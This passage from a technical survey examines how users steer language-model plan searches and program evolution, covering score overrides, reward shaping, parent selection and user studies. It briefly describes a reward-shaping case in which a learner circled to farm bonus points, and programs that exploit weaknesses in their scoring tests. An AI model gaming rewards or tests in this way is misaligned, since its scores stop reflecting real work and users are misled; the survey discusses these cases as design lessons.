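All of these changes affect the search but not the language models. In their 2025 survey, Wei and colleagues distinguish rewards that guide a single search from rewards used to train a model. If a developer later trained a model on the scored tree, the effect of an override would last well beyond the search, and a number that a user entered to get past one obstacle could influence plans for other people.

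### Criteria that change as people grade

To rewrite a criterion, users have to know what they want from it, and they often find out only by grading outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this about users of EvalGen, an interface for building automatic checks of a language model's output. A model suggests criteria, which the user can edit. The user then grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the program selects the checks that agree best with those grades.

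Nine practitioners tried EvalGen on a prompt that extracts the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

Two participants, for example, had a criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output that contained an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant, who was unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

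People can also mean different things by the same criterion. All participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One didn't want the program to extract Nike at all if the tweet had "#Nike", while another wanted to keep the name and drop only the # sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and suited only the second person. An LLM judge could misread a short criterion in the same way.

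Nine people working on one task can't show how common drift is among users of a plan search. But if it happens there, it adds to the problem of mixed standards, because a user's earlier overrides may rest on an idea they have since given up. Old explanations can also contradict the new definition, and the judges would then have both in their prompts. An interface could show users their earlier overrides whenever they edit a criterion, and ask which still apply.

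Participants in the EvalGen study went back and changed earlier grades, and several were glad they could. But one participant twice graded an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. A program that stored those grades as examples would learn from judgements the person no longer held.

VIDEE's users also have less to learn from than Shankar's participants, who graded finished outputs, because VIDEE's users rate a proposed step before anyone has run it. Both expert participants in VIDEE's user study wanted to compare plans by their results. Users might learn from the results what a criterion had left out, but by then the search would be over, and VIDEE doesn't feed results back into it.

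The user's score isn't always the better one, either. Five of Shankar's participants doubted their own grades on some criteria. A word limit, for example, is hard to check by eye but easy to check with a line of code. Overrides make the most sense when the answer depends on the user's aims or knowledge.

### How an override changes a plan's value

One of Shankar's participants said that some criteria can fail occasionally, while others "must absolutely pass". Whether an override can enforce a must-pass criterion depends on how the program combines the scores of individual steps into a value for the whole plan.

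VIDEE combines the scores of a plan's n steps using the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root. Lee and colleagues chose it to penalise low-scoring steps. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by n, penalises them less.

| Step scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
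| 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The same score override can lead to different plans depending on how the planner averages step scores. Suppose a second plan has three steps that each score 0.55, and the user lowers the score of one step in the first plan to 0.2. The second plan then wins by 0.55 to 0.50 under the geometric mean, but the first plan still wins by 0.60 to 0.55 under the arithmetic mean.

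Raising a score has much the same effect under either rule, so the geometric mean mainly makes lowering a score count for more. This effect weakens in longer plans. Lowering one step's score to 0.2 reduces a three-step plan's score from 0.80 to 0.50, but a five-step plan's only to 0.61.

A score of zero rules out every plan that contains the step, however good the other steps are. This would let users set the absolute requirement that Shankar's participant asked for, if they can enter a zero. Lee and colleagues describe ratings from 1 to 5 that the program combines and rescales to a range from 0 to 1. If it divides by five, the lowest possible score is 0.2 and no rating can rule out a step. If it turns a rating of 1 into 0, the lowest rating on every criterion removes all plans that contain the step, whether the ratings come from a user or the judges, and a user might do this without meaning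 to. A separate "never use this step" control would be clearer than a number at the end of a scale.

### Hints that leave the best plan unchanged

Users may raise a score because they think the judge was wrong, or because they want the search to look at a step sooner. A plain override has the same effect in both cases. Raising a promising step from 0.8 to 1.0 directs the search toward it, but also raises the final value of every plan that contains it, so a plan could be selected because the user was curious about one of its steps.

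Researchers met this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers often add extra rewards as hints, which is called reward shaping. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm taught a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the starting point.

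Klassen gives a small numerical example. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal gains 100. The designer then adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, so a move forward gains 2 points while a move back still loses 1. Going back and forth therefore gains 1 point each round trip, and with no limit on the number of moves, doing this forever scores higher than reaching the goal.

Taking the bonus back when the cyclist turns round fixes this. If a move away from the goal loses an extra 3, going forward and back loses 2 in total, as it did before the hints.

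Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting, γ equals 1 and the extra reward is the change in potential. Ng and colleagues proved that such rewards never change which behaviour is best. They also proved that no other kind of extra reward can guarantee this unless the designer knows more about the problem in advance.

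In the proof, Q(s, a) is the best total reward available after taking action a in state s. The extra rewards change this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the order of the actions stays the same.

A plan search could use the same idea, with each partial plan as a state. If a plan's value is the sum of its step scores, the program can add 0.2 to a step the user finds interesting and subtract 0.2 from every step that directly follows it. The step scores higher when the search first reaches it, but the total for every complete plan that continues past it stays the same. The last step of a plan can't have this bonus because no later step would cancel it.

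With VIDEE's geometric mean, the program would need to multiply instead. For a plan with three steps scored 0.8, it could multiply the first score by 1.25 to get 1.0 and divide the second by 1.25 to get 0.64. The product would stay at 0.512 and the geometric mean at 0.80. No system covered here does this for user overrides.

The guarantee concerns which plan is best among all possible plans. A search that stops early may still return a different plan because of the hint, which is the reason to give one. VIDEE users can get a similar effect without changing the scores by picking the node by hand.

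If a user makes an ordinary override, cutting a step's score from 0.8 to 0.2, and the program doesn't compensate for the cut, every plan with that step loses value. The lower value is correct if the judge had overrated the step. An interface could offer separate controls for "look here sooner" and "this score is wrong".

A change to the scoring criteria can alter which plan wins even if it shifts every step's score equally. Suppose one plan has steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another has three steps scored 0.63. Under the geometric mean, the second plan wins by 0.630 to 0.624. If new wording leads the judges to score every step 0.1 higher, the first plan wins by 0.737 to 0.730.

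Low overrides carry a risk that high ones don't, because they can keep a learner from finding out that they are wrong. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, proved that hints of Ng's kind have the same effect on common learning methods as different starting values. A learner will try an option whose starting value is too high and find out, but it may avoid one whose value is too low and never get the evidence that would correct it. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem when starting values are too low. It grows much more slowly when starting values are high and actions are predictable.

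A planner limited to 80 nodes cannot test everything, so a score that is too high also wastes expansions on weak steps. The user will at least see those steps, whereas a score that is too low keeps the better steps from ever appearing in the tree.

### When the user's rating is the reward

In VIDEE, the user corrects ratings from LLM judges. A search can also get its reward directly from the user. *VisInteract* (2026) describes such a system, Vis-MCTS, which draws charts from a database. It is designed for requests that are ambiguous, incomplete or wrong, such as one for the "top five" products that doesn't say whether to rank them by revenue or units sold. In all the paper's experiments, the "user" is a language-model agent that has the right answer.

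Each node in the tree is one action by the program, which can query the database, write code that draws a chart, ask the user a question, or finish. A complete path is one attempt at the chart. The program makes ten attempts per request, each with up to 20 steps, and allows at most three alternatives at any point. New attempts can start from the middle of old ones.

If an attempt produces a working chart, the simulated user gives it a satisfaction score from 1 to 10 and says what is wrong with it. That score is the reward. Failed attempts get a reward of zero and don't go to the simulated user. After ten attempts, the program returns the chart with the highest score.

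A single score for a whole attempt doesn't identify which step went wrong. Suppose the program retrieved the right data but drew the wrong kind of chart, and the user gives it 2 out of 10. Ordinary backpropagation would pass a reward of 0.20 to every step, including the correct query. The search would then tend to avoid that query, although only the chart needed to change.

Vis-MCTS divides the user's score into three parts. A language model looks at the chart, the steps and the user's comment, and rates the data, the design and the match with the user's intention from 1 to 10. The program rescales these ratings so that their weighted average equals the user's score divided by 10. The rescaled data rating then becomes the reward for the database queries, the design rating for the chart code and the intention rating for the questions.

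In the example in *VisInteract*, the user gives a chart 2 out of 10 and says they expected bars that rank counties from largest to smallest. The model rates the data 10, the design 3 and the intention 2. The weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the calculation runs as follows:

| Part | Model's rating | Weight | Rating × weight | Reward after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.357 |
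| Design | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.107 |
| Intention | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.071 |

The weighted ratings add up to 5.6. The program multiplies each rating by 2/5.6 and divides the result by 10, which gives the rewards in the last column. The query now gets 0.357 instead of 0.20, and the chart code gets 0.107. No reward can exceed 1, so for some high scores the program reduces the largest reward to 1, and the total comes out a little lower than the user's score.

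The split reduces unfair blame between different kinds of steps, but not among steps of the same kind. If an attempt contains a good query and a bad one, both get the same data reward. The user gives only the total and a comment, and a language model assigns blame to individual steps. A person could instead rate the three parts directly. Four of Shankar's nine participants similarly asked to grade each criterion separately.

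Under the strictest measure, a request is solved only if both the code and the finished chart meet every requirement on a hidden list. With Qwen3.5-flash, Vis-MCTS solved 51.46% of the 1,098 test requests. The best alternative, which made ten separate attempts and kept the one the simulated user preferred, solved 38.06%. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview, the figures were 57.19% and 40.92%.

*VisInteract* attributes these gains to the tree, because both methods had ten attempts. But Vis-MCTS also carries the user's answers and criticisms from one attempt to the next, while the separate attempts each begin without them. Tests that removed one part at a time, all with Qwen3.5-flash, show how much this matters:

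| Version | Requests solved |
|---|---|
| Full Vis-MCTS | 51.46% |
| No text questions to the user | 44.08% |
| Same reward for every step | 43.26% |
| Ten separate attempts, best one kept | 38.06% |
| No shared memory between attempts | 34.06% |
| No ratings or criticism of charts | 24.24% |

Without the shared memory, the tree search did worse than ten separate attempts. The tree helped when combined with what the user had said, but there is no sign that it helped by itself. Dividing the score added 8.20 points. The choice of weights hardly mattered, since five settings stayed within 1.64 points of one another.

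The largest loss came from removing the user's view of the charts. That removes both the score and the written criticism, so the test can't show which mattered more. The loss of 17.40 points without shared memory suggests that the written criticism was important. Unlike a score, which ranks attempts for the search, a comment can describe what the model should change.

The simulated user makes all of these numbers hard to apply to people. It has the correct chart beside it when it rates a chart. When it answers a question, it has the relevant items from the list of requirements used in the final test. Its instructions are to describe problems without giving the solution, but the comment in the worked example names both the chart type and the bar order. *VisInteract* acknowledges that real users may be noisier and less consistent. They may also not know what they want until they see a few charts,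 as happened with Shankar's participants.

The experiments therefore show that a search can make good use of accurate and patient feedback, but not how much of the gain would remain if a person gave the feedback. One request took about 20 minutes on average, including network delays, and required up to ten chart ratings as well as answers to questions. In a separate test, cutting the attempts from ten to six lowered the success rate by almost 12 points, so a person who tired of rating charts would lose much of the benefit.

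## Adding, banning and redirecting branches

Changing scores only helps if the generator has already proposed a good step, so some interfaces let users change the tree itself. Users can add or delete steps, stop the search from building on a node, combine two nodes, or tell the generator what to try next.

### Adding and deleting steps

VIDEE users can add children to a node and delete or regenerate a branch. If a plan lacks the summary step that Lee and colleagues often found missing, a user can add it, which rewriting a criterion could not do. iToT users can similarly write their own next step.

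The search may still never expand the added step. Suppose the judges score it 0.50 and score the generator's alternative 0.80. Exploit will not expand the added step unless the alternative's average falls below 0.50, so the user also has to pick the step by hand or raise its score. The addition affects only one place in the tree, and every other branch still lacks a summary.

The position of the added step also matters. If the summary has to come before an "extract topics" step that already has several steps below it, adding the summary as a child of the root starts a new branch, and the generator has to propose the later steps again. VIDEE users can also adjust the chosen plan just before execution, but the search has ended by then and will not compare the changed plan with others.

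*Narrative Studio* (Ghaffari and Hokamp, 2025) describes a story-writing interface that can grow a tree in both directions. From any event, the user can ask the model for an effect that follows it or a cause that comes before it, with an optional instruction such as "Adopt a humorous tone." A planner could insert missing steps in the same way and keep the later ones. If the new step summarized documents, for example, the planner would need to rate the later steps again because they would now work on the summaries instead of the full documents. Ghaffari and Hokamp tested only the system's automatic search, not branching by hand.

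Deleting a branch removes its steps, but their scores may remain in the averages of the steps above. Suppose four of branch A's six scores are 0.90 and two are 0.60, which gives the mean of 0.80 from the earlier example. The user then deletes the two steps that scored 0.60. If the program also subtracts their scores and visits, A's mean rises to 0.90 and its UCT value to 1.26, well ahead of B's 1.06. If the program leaves the averages alone, A's UCT value stays at 1.11, only slightly above B's 1.08.

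Subtracting the scores makes sense if the two steps were unlucky samples. But if A tends to lead to weak steps, subtracting their scores removes the evidence of this, and the next expansion may produce more weak steps.

The generator may propose a deleted step again, since each expansion is a fresh sample. Narrative Studio reduces repetition by including earlier proposals in the prompt and asking the model for something different. A planner could include deleted steps in the same way, preferably with the user's reason for deleting them.

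### How program evolution chooses parents

EvoMaestro (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a wider set of controls for program evolution, the kind of search that AlphaEvolve uses, in which every node is a complete program. In each round, the system selects one or more existing programs as parents, and a language model edits one parent or combines several into a new program. Many systems also divide the programs into "islands" that develop separately, with occasional exchanges, so that one early success does not take over the whole search.

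Parent selection is the equivalent of choosing a node to expand. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, an open-source system for program evolution, give two formulas for it. One ranks the programs by score, with rank r = 1 for the best, and selects each with a probability proportional to

1 / r^α

The designer sets α. At zero every program has the same chance, and at very high values the system always picks the best. With three programs, the chances are as follows:

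| Program | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 1, after a ban on the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 33% | 55% | 73% | 0% |
| Second | 33% | 27% | 18% | 67% |
| Third | 33% | 18% | 8% | 33% |

The last column assumes that the system ranks the remaining programs again after a user bans the best one.

The other formula multiplies a measure of performance by 1 / (1 + number of children), so it favours programs that the search has rarely built on, much as the bonus in UCT does. A program with a performance value of 0.9 and eight children has a weight of 0.10, while one with a value of 0.5 and no children has a weight of 0.50 and is five times as likely to be the next parent.

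### Suggest, Merge, Ban and pacing

EvoMaestro lets the user override parent selection and tell the model what to write. With Suggest, the user picks a program and describes a change in plain language. The system adds this description to the model's prompt and produces one new child. It also drafts a recommendation that the user can accept, edit or ignore.

A suggestion can have side effects on the automatic search. Under ShinkaEvolve's second formula, a program's weight is halved when it gets its first child. If the system counts a child made from a user's suggestion like any other, suggesting a change to a promising new program makes the search less likely to return to that program. ShinkaEvolve also filters new programs. If one is more than about 95% similar to an existing program by its measure, a language model decides whether the difference is meaningful enough to keep it. This could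 reject a user's suggestion, which may be a one-line change, so a system with such a filter should exempt suggestions from it.

Merge combines two programs, again with optional instructions. The user picks one, and EvoMaestro recommends five partners by their quality and their difference from it, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

recommendation = λ × difference + (1 − λ) × quality

At the default λ of 0.6, a partner with a difference of 0.9 and a quality of 0.4 scores 0.70, ahead of one with a difference of 0.4 and a quality of 0.9, which scores 0.60. If the user lowers λ to 0.3, the second partner leads by 0.75 to 0.55. Partners from another island and those in the system's archive of good programs also get small bonuses. Liang and colleagues point out that the formula can't measure whether two ideas would work well together, so the user still has to compare the programs.

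By default, the system measures how much ideas differ by comparing the model's descriptions of its changes and the reasoning behind them. This helps users compare ideas without reading code, but a description can be wrong about what the code does. Users can switch to comparing the code itself.

Ban stops the system from selecting a program as a parent, but the program stays in the tree, dimmed. One participant in the later user study liked Ban because it stopped the model from "wasting tokens repeating the same strategy". However, a ban applies to a single program, so other programs with the same strategy can still become parents. ShinkaEvolve also puts extra programs in the prompt as inspiration, so a banned program's strategy could return that way unless the ban covers inspiration too.

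Users can switch between three pacing modes at any time. Auto runs freely, Wait pauses between generations, and Manual produces one program at a time.

None of EvoMaestro's steering controls changes a program's score. In VIDEE, scores are a model's assessments, and the user may know better. EvoMaestro gets its scores by running each program with a test that the user supplies before the search begins, and giving a slow program a higher score would not make it faster. But the test can have a weakness that programs exploit. A user who notices this can ban the program, but others that use the same trick will still score well. Fixing the problem requires changing the test, which none of the steering controls can do.

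### What users wanted, and a week of steering

Liang and colleagues first interviewed eight engineers and graduate students for about an hour each. The participants explored a finished ShinkaEvolve run of about 50 programs while thinking aloud, then reacted to sketches of possible controls.

Most of their difficulties arose before they got to steering. They could see each program's code and score but not the idea behind it, and comparing programs was tedious. A co-author who knew ShinkaEvolve well had been pasting code into ChatGPT to ask what it did and writing down scores by hand.

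Participants also wanted to intervene. One asked to choose which programs should continue and to stop the others. Another liked the idea of making suggestions, but wanted the system to propose some. Opinions on merging differed, and one participant wondered whether it defeated the purpose of an evolutionary search. Two said that how involved they would want to be depends on the problem. Participants were reacting to sketches, so their answers show what they thought they would want.

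The same co-author then used the finished system for about 16 hours over seven days. The task, adapted from a programming contest, was to route traffic through a large computing cluster while avoiding congestion and costly changes to the network. Each program had 50 seconds to run.

The search first produced 92 programs automatically, and the best scored 44k. The co-author checked the running times of the top programs and found that none took longer than 20 seconds. He used Suggest to tell the model to keep searching until just before the time limit, and the new program scored 44.5k. He noticed that another program's method might complement the 44k program, so he merged the two, and the result scored 45.0k. By the end, the search had produced more than 200 programs, and the best, number 144, scored 45.8k.

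The first suggestion is a good example of what a person can add. The co-author found that the best programs left time unused, a specific and measurable waste, and told the model how to use it. He had read in the automatic summary that earlier attempts to search up to a time limit had mostly failed and that the successful programs adapted their number of attempts, which made him ask whether the best ones were using all the time they had.

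It is much less clear how much steering contributed to the final score. Liang and colleagues didn't run the same search without intervention, and that search might also have passed 44k in its next hundred programs. The co-author intervened less as the week went on, so some of the later improvement may have come from the automatic search. He had helped shape the design and was unusually motivated, and Liang and colleagues present the week only as an illustration of how an expert might work.

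EvoMaestro's default threshold for drawing the user's attention to a program is also much too high to flag improvements as small as those on this task. It flags a program if it scores at least 15% higher than its parent. The suggestion improved the score by about 1%, from 44k to 44.5k, and the merged program scored about 2% more than the 44k program, one of its two parents. The user can change the threshold, which affects only the highlighting, not the search.

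### The study with 12 participants

Liang and colleagues also compared EvoMaestro with ShinkaEvolve's web interface. Twelve people with experience in algorithm design or optimisation, three of whom had taken part in the interviews, used both. They worked on two problems, planning a drone's flight path and assigning computing tasks to servers, with about 50 existing programs for each. Participants varied in which interface they used first and which problem they worked on with each.

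With each interface, participants spent 15 minutes finding promising programs, describing the main strategies and looking for programs that exploited weaknesses in the test. They then spent 10 minutes on interventions. Afterwards they rated the interface and their workload on seven-point scales:

| Median rating | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve interface |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the search (higher is better) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
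| Overall workload (lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Success at the task (lower is better) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The differences in overall workload, mental demand and frustration were statistically significant, as were those on all five questions about understanding. Participants felt they understood the search better with EvoMaestro, but did not feel more successful at the task. Liang and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct, so we don't know whether participants actually understood more or were better at spotting programs that exploited the test.

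ShinkaEvolve's interface has no steering controls. During the intervention part of the study, its users could only write down what they would have changed, while EvoMaestro's users made a suggestion and a merge in a live search. EvoMaestro also has a different layout, summaries, comparison tools and a chat assistant that explains code, any of which could account for its better ratings. To isolate the effect of steering, the researchers would need to compare EvoMaestro with a version that lacks only the steering controls.

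Participants rated the steering controls highly, with medians of 6.0 to 6.5, but they weren't asked equivalent questions about the other interface. The study also didn't measure the quality of the final programs, so it provides no evidence that the participants' interventions improved them.

Several participants said they trusted the results more because they could intervene. One said that the constraints people add are "visible on the system, making it easy to trust". But a visible constraint only shows what the user asked for, and the user still has to check the code or the test results to find out whether the new program follows it.

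*IRIS* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree search for research ideas in which each node holds a complete proposal. The search uses UCT and can expand a node in four ways, one of which is to revise the proposal using the user's feedback. Users can also reject parts of the automatic review as irrelevant, and the program then calculates the node's reward from the remaining parts.

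Eight researchers used IRIS for about an hour per session. Two found their idea substantially better afterwards, four marginally better and two about the same. An LLM judge rated the proposals 0.5 points higher on a ten-point scale after three rounds of interaction. The proposals also gained 12 Elo points in head-to-head comparisons, which on the standard scale means winning about 52% of the time. The study did not compare IRIS with the automatic search alone, and the judge's scores agreed only weakly to moderately with people's rankings. IRIS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, and current models may respond to feedback quite differently.

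### Asking a model to steer

EvoMaestro's users choose the parent themselves, while in other systems a language model chooses it and people steer by talking to the model. *Discovering Crystal Structure Prediction Algorithms with an AI Co-Scientist* (Seong, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes a search for programs that predict how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Claude Opus 4.7 runs the search as the orchestrator. It decides which program to develop and whether to improve it, repair it or propose a new method. All human requests go through it.

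At one point, the programs were placing atoms on a grid, which limited precision. The human asked the system to recover the lost precision but keep the grid. The orchestrator chose the best program so far and added the request to the prompt for improving it. The model then wrote a component that predicts how far each atom lies from the centre of its grid cell.

In another case, the human pointed out that the same chemical compound can form several crystal structures and that random sampling was missing some of them. The model responded with a method that spreads samples across different kinds of symmetry. The final program found 79.06% of the known structures in the main test with this method and 75.50% without it. The best earlier system found 70.87%.

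The request therefore led to a useful component. But Seong and colleagues don't report a search run without human requests, so the orchestrator might have found the same improvement on its own. They also had a fast test that closely matched the real goal, and they expect such searches to be harder where experiments are slow or the measure is poor.

This way of steering demands less of the user. The request about precision came after the search had tried more than 300 candidates, and the user didn't have to find the right one to improve. Seong and colleagues see human attention as a bottleneck and suggest that future systems keep a short record of what they have tried, why it worked or failed, and which decisions need a person.

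The drawback of an orchestrator is that it interprets the request before the generator does. With Suggest, the user chooses the parent program and the system passes the guidance to the generator. An orchestrator may choose a different program from the one the user had in mind, or leave out part of the request when it writes the prompt. An interface could reduce this risk by showing the chosen program and the full prompt before the work begins.

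### Searches without a selection formula

TreeFlex also has no selection formula; the model itself picks the next node. According to Li and colleagues, the surrounding program restores the node and checks that the model's request is valid, but never chooses where to search. TreeFlex has no controls for a human user.

When a formula chooses the next branch, a user can work out what the search will do. In the earlier example, UCT expands branch A twice more and then turns to B, and the user can calculate how large an override would have to be to change that order. If a model chooses instead, the user can ask it to return to B but can't calculate in advance how much weight it will give the request relative to the rest of its prompt.

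How the model searches can also change with training. On software tasks, Li and colleagues found that the untrained model returned to an earlier node in 43.0% of its searches. After training, it did so in 12.2%, although it solved more tasks (54.9%, up from 51.1%). When they gave longer searches more weight in training, it returned to an earlier node in 24.7%. Each result comes from a single training run, but a user who had learned how one version searches could be surprised by the next. When a formula guides the search instead, the designer can see and change the setting that controls this behaviour.

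A formula also makes the search easier to explain. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proposes a system in which users ask questions about a search in ordinary language. A language model finds the relevant part of the tree and bases its answer on the recorded visits and values. If the answer is that the search left branch A because branch B's bonus had grown larger, the user can check the numbers. When a model chooses the node instead of a formula, it can generate a reason, but there may be no record showing whether that was the real reason.

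Researchers can also test a formula separately. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) compares four rules for selecting parents in one system, with the same starting program, model and number of iterations. In TreeFlex, the same model chooses the node and does the work, so changing how it chooses can also change how it does the work.

*EvoX* (2026) describes one design in between, a search that keeps an explicit strategy for selecting parents and the kind of change to make, but revises that strategy as it runs. A user could inspect the current strategy, but would have to check it again after each revision.

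Even with a formula, the user doesn't understand everything, because in VIDEE the scores that go into it come from language models. Some controls don't need a formula. TreeFlex's model has to name a node and an instruction each time it moves, so an interface could pause there and let the user change either one. The surrounding program could also enforce a ban by refusing any request to continue from a banned node. It already limits each node to two children on software tasks. Unlike a ban in the prompt, a ban in the program's code would hold even if the model misinterpreted or ignored the user's wishes.

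## Which planning errors these controls can and cannot correct

A control can correct an error only if it changes the part of the planner where the error arose. Suppose a VIDEE plan fails because the documents are too long for the language model to read at once. Several different errors could produce this same failure, and each needs a different control. The generator may never have proposed a step that shortens the documents, or the judges may have underrated that step. The scoring criteria may not account for document length. Or the plan may include the step, but the program that carries it out shortens the wrong text.

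### A good step with a low score

Most of the controls suit cases where the right step is in the tree but the judges have underrated it. The user can expand the step by hand, raise its score or select a final path that runs through it. The user only has to recognise the right step, as the student in the iToT example did with the graph proof.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often this error makes a search fail. They used beam search, which builds solutions step by step and keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions. At each step, the generator wrote 64 candidates, a trained model called a verifier scored them, as LLM judges do in VIDEE, and the search kept the top eight. Yu and colleagues then had the generator finish each candidate several times, and counted the candidate as valid if at least one attempt reached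 the correct answer.

In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and the problems, the generator wrote at least one valid candidate at some step, but the search kept none of them. In the rest, there was a step where the generator wrote no valid candidate. The models were small and are now old, so the shares may differ for current planners. But if plan searches fail in a similar way, a person who can spot good steps could rescue many of the failed searches.

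A user can choose a step that the planner scored too low only if the search has kept that step. Beam search discards the candidates it doesn't select, so the user can't go back to them. Monte Carlo tree search keeps low-scoring steps in the tree, and VIDEE adds only two at a time, so a user could realistically read them all. Reading 64 candidates after every step would be much less practical.

Yu and colleagues also found that the verifiers failed more often on harder problems and on kinds of problems missing from their training. A user may be least sure of the right step on those problems.

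### A missing step

If the right step isn't in the tree, the user has to add it or, in EvoMaestro, describe it with Suggest. This takes more knowledge than picking a step, because the user has to notice that something is missing even though every step on the screen may look reasonable. EvoMaestro's expert did this when he noticed the unused running time.

Lee and colleagues' comparison of VIDEE's automatic plans with expert ones shows how such gaps arise. They recreated two published methods for analysing text: LLooM, which extracts high-level concepts from research abstracts, and TnT-LLM, which uses people's conversations with a chatbot to work out what they want. VIDEE then searched for its own plans for the same goals, without human steering, until every branch of the tree had ended. It took the path with the highest value. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, compared the generated and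 expert plans without being told which was which.

The model preferred VIDEE's plan in 6 of 10 comparisons: 2 of 5 against LLooM and 4 of 5 against TnT-LLM. Lee and colleagues had decided in advance to call the plans comparable unless the model consistently preferred the expert ones. That test is lenient with so few comparisons, as the 95% confidence interval for VIDEE's share runs from about 26% to 88%. The model also judged the plans without seeing what they produced.

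The model's reasons are more informative than the count. They included directness as a strength of VIDEE's plans and extra steps as a weakness of the expert plans, such as LLooM's first step, which summarises each document as bullet points. But they also included summaries of long documents as a strength of the expert plans, which VIDEE's plans often lacked. Summarising was therefore treated as needless in some comparisons and essential in others. Whether it is needed depends on the length of the documents, which a user can easily check.

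A longer search would not necessarily have filled the gap. If the generator proposes a summary in one expansion out of ten, regenerating the branch five times gives a 41% chance of seeing at least one. If it never proposes one, regenerating won't help. VIDEE's prompt limits plans to five steps and prohibits steps for validation, reporting and some other purposes. VIDEE leaves checking to a later stage, where LLM judges can rate results, but only for tasks that produce text.

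A user can add a validation step by hand, but VIDEE may not be able to run it, because it carries out plans using a fixed list of 15 kinds of task that doesn't include validation. A simple check, such as counting the documents, might still be possible through the list's general data transformation task. VIDEE also doesn't use document dates or other metadata, so a step that tracks topics over time would lack the data it needs.

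### A criterion that measures the wrong thing

Sometimes the judges apply a criterion correctly, but the criterion leaves out something important. The user can recognize this when the same mistake appears throughout the tree, and then has to rewrite the criterion. To do so, the user must be able to say what a good plan needs, not just see that one step is bad.

VIDEE's complexity criterion measures whether a step is simple enough to run as a single operation. Neither this nor the coherence and importance criteria covers whether the plan can handle the amount of data. A plan without a summary step could therefore get top ratings throughout and still fail on long documents.

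Rewriting a criterion cannot penalise a plan for a missing step, because VIDEE rates steps individually and a missing step gets no score. The program would need a criterion for the whole plan, such as whether it can handle the longest document in the collection.

The criteria probably also improve plans in some ways. Lee and colleagues suggest that the coherence and importance scores may explain why VIDEE's plans were so direct. A user who rewrites a criterion to fix one fault could lose such a benefit without noticing.

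### A sound step carried out wrongly

VIDEE turns the chosen plan into executable tasks and generates settings for each, including the unit of analysis, which is the kind of item the task works on. For example, if VIDEE has sorted 2,000 customer comments into eight groups and the next task is to label the groups, the unit should be the group, which gives eight labels. Lee and colleagues found that VIDEE sometimes chose the document instead, which in this example would give a label for each of the 2,000 comments.

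When the only error is in a task's settings, no control on the search tree can fix it, because the step belongs in the plan, its description is accurate and its score is appropriate. The user has to correct the settings and run the task again, which VIDEE allows on its execution page.

Lee and colleagues say these errors are hard to detect and recover from, and that only human intervention can currently deal with them. They don't report how often the errors occur. VIDEE often carries out a good plan well. In the same experiment, they gave it an expert plan and let it generate all the settings. Over ten runs on samples of 210 Wikipedia articles, the results covered 83% of the known topics on average, against about 53% for each of two simpler methods.

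A user can catch a wrong unit without reading any code, because the number of results reveals it. In Lee and colleagues' user study, six graduate students had to find and fix errors the researchers had put into a set of tasks. Many began by comparing the unit they expected with the one each task used, and eventually found the cause without help. However, they had been told to look for errors, which makes errors easier to find than in ordinary use.

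*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides clearer evidence that a control has to act where the error occurs. In the experiment, 248 people used an agent running GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, check and change each action, do both or do neither.

One task was to arrange a trip to Japan. The agent's plan was correct, but when carrying it out the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

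| What users could do | Trips arranged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| Edit the plan | 3% |
| Check and change each action | 23% |
| Both | 22% |

Editing the plan didn't help because the errors came from how the agent carried it out. Checking the agent's actions did help, but more than three quarters of the trips were still wrong. Across all six tasks and all groups, the agent carried out top-rated plans correctly only 66.7% of the time. These rates are out of date because current agents are much more capable than GPT-3.5, but they can still fail to carry out a good plan.

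### A description that doesn't match the program

In program search, the user often decides which program to develop, merge or ban by reading a short generated summary of each one. If a summary is wrong, the controls still work as designed, but the user applies them to the wrong program. For example, someone who wants to stop a strategy may ban a program that doesn't use it and leave one that does.

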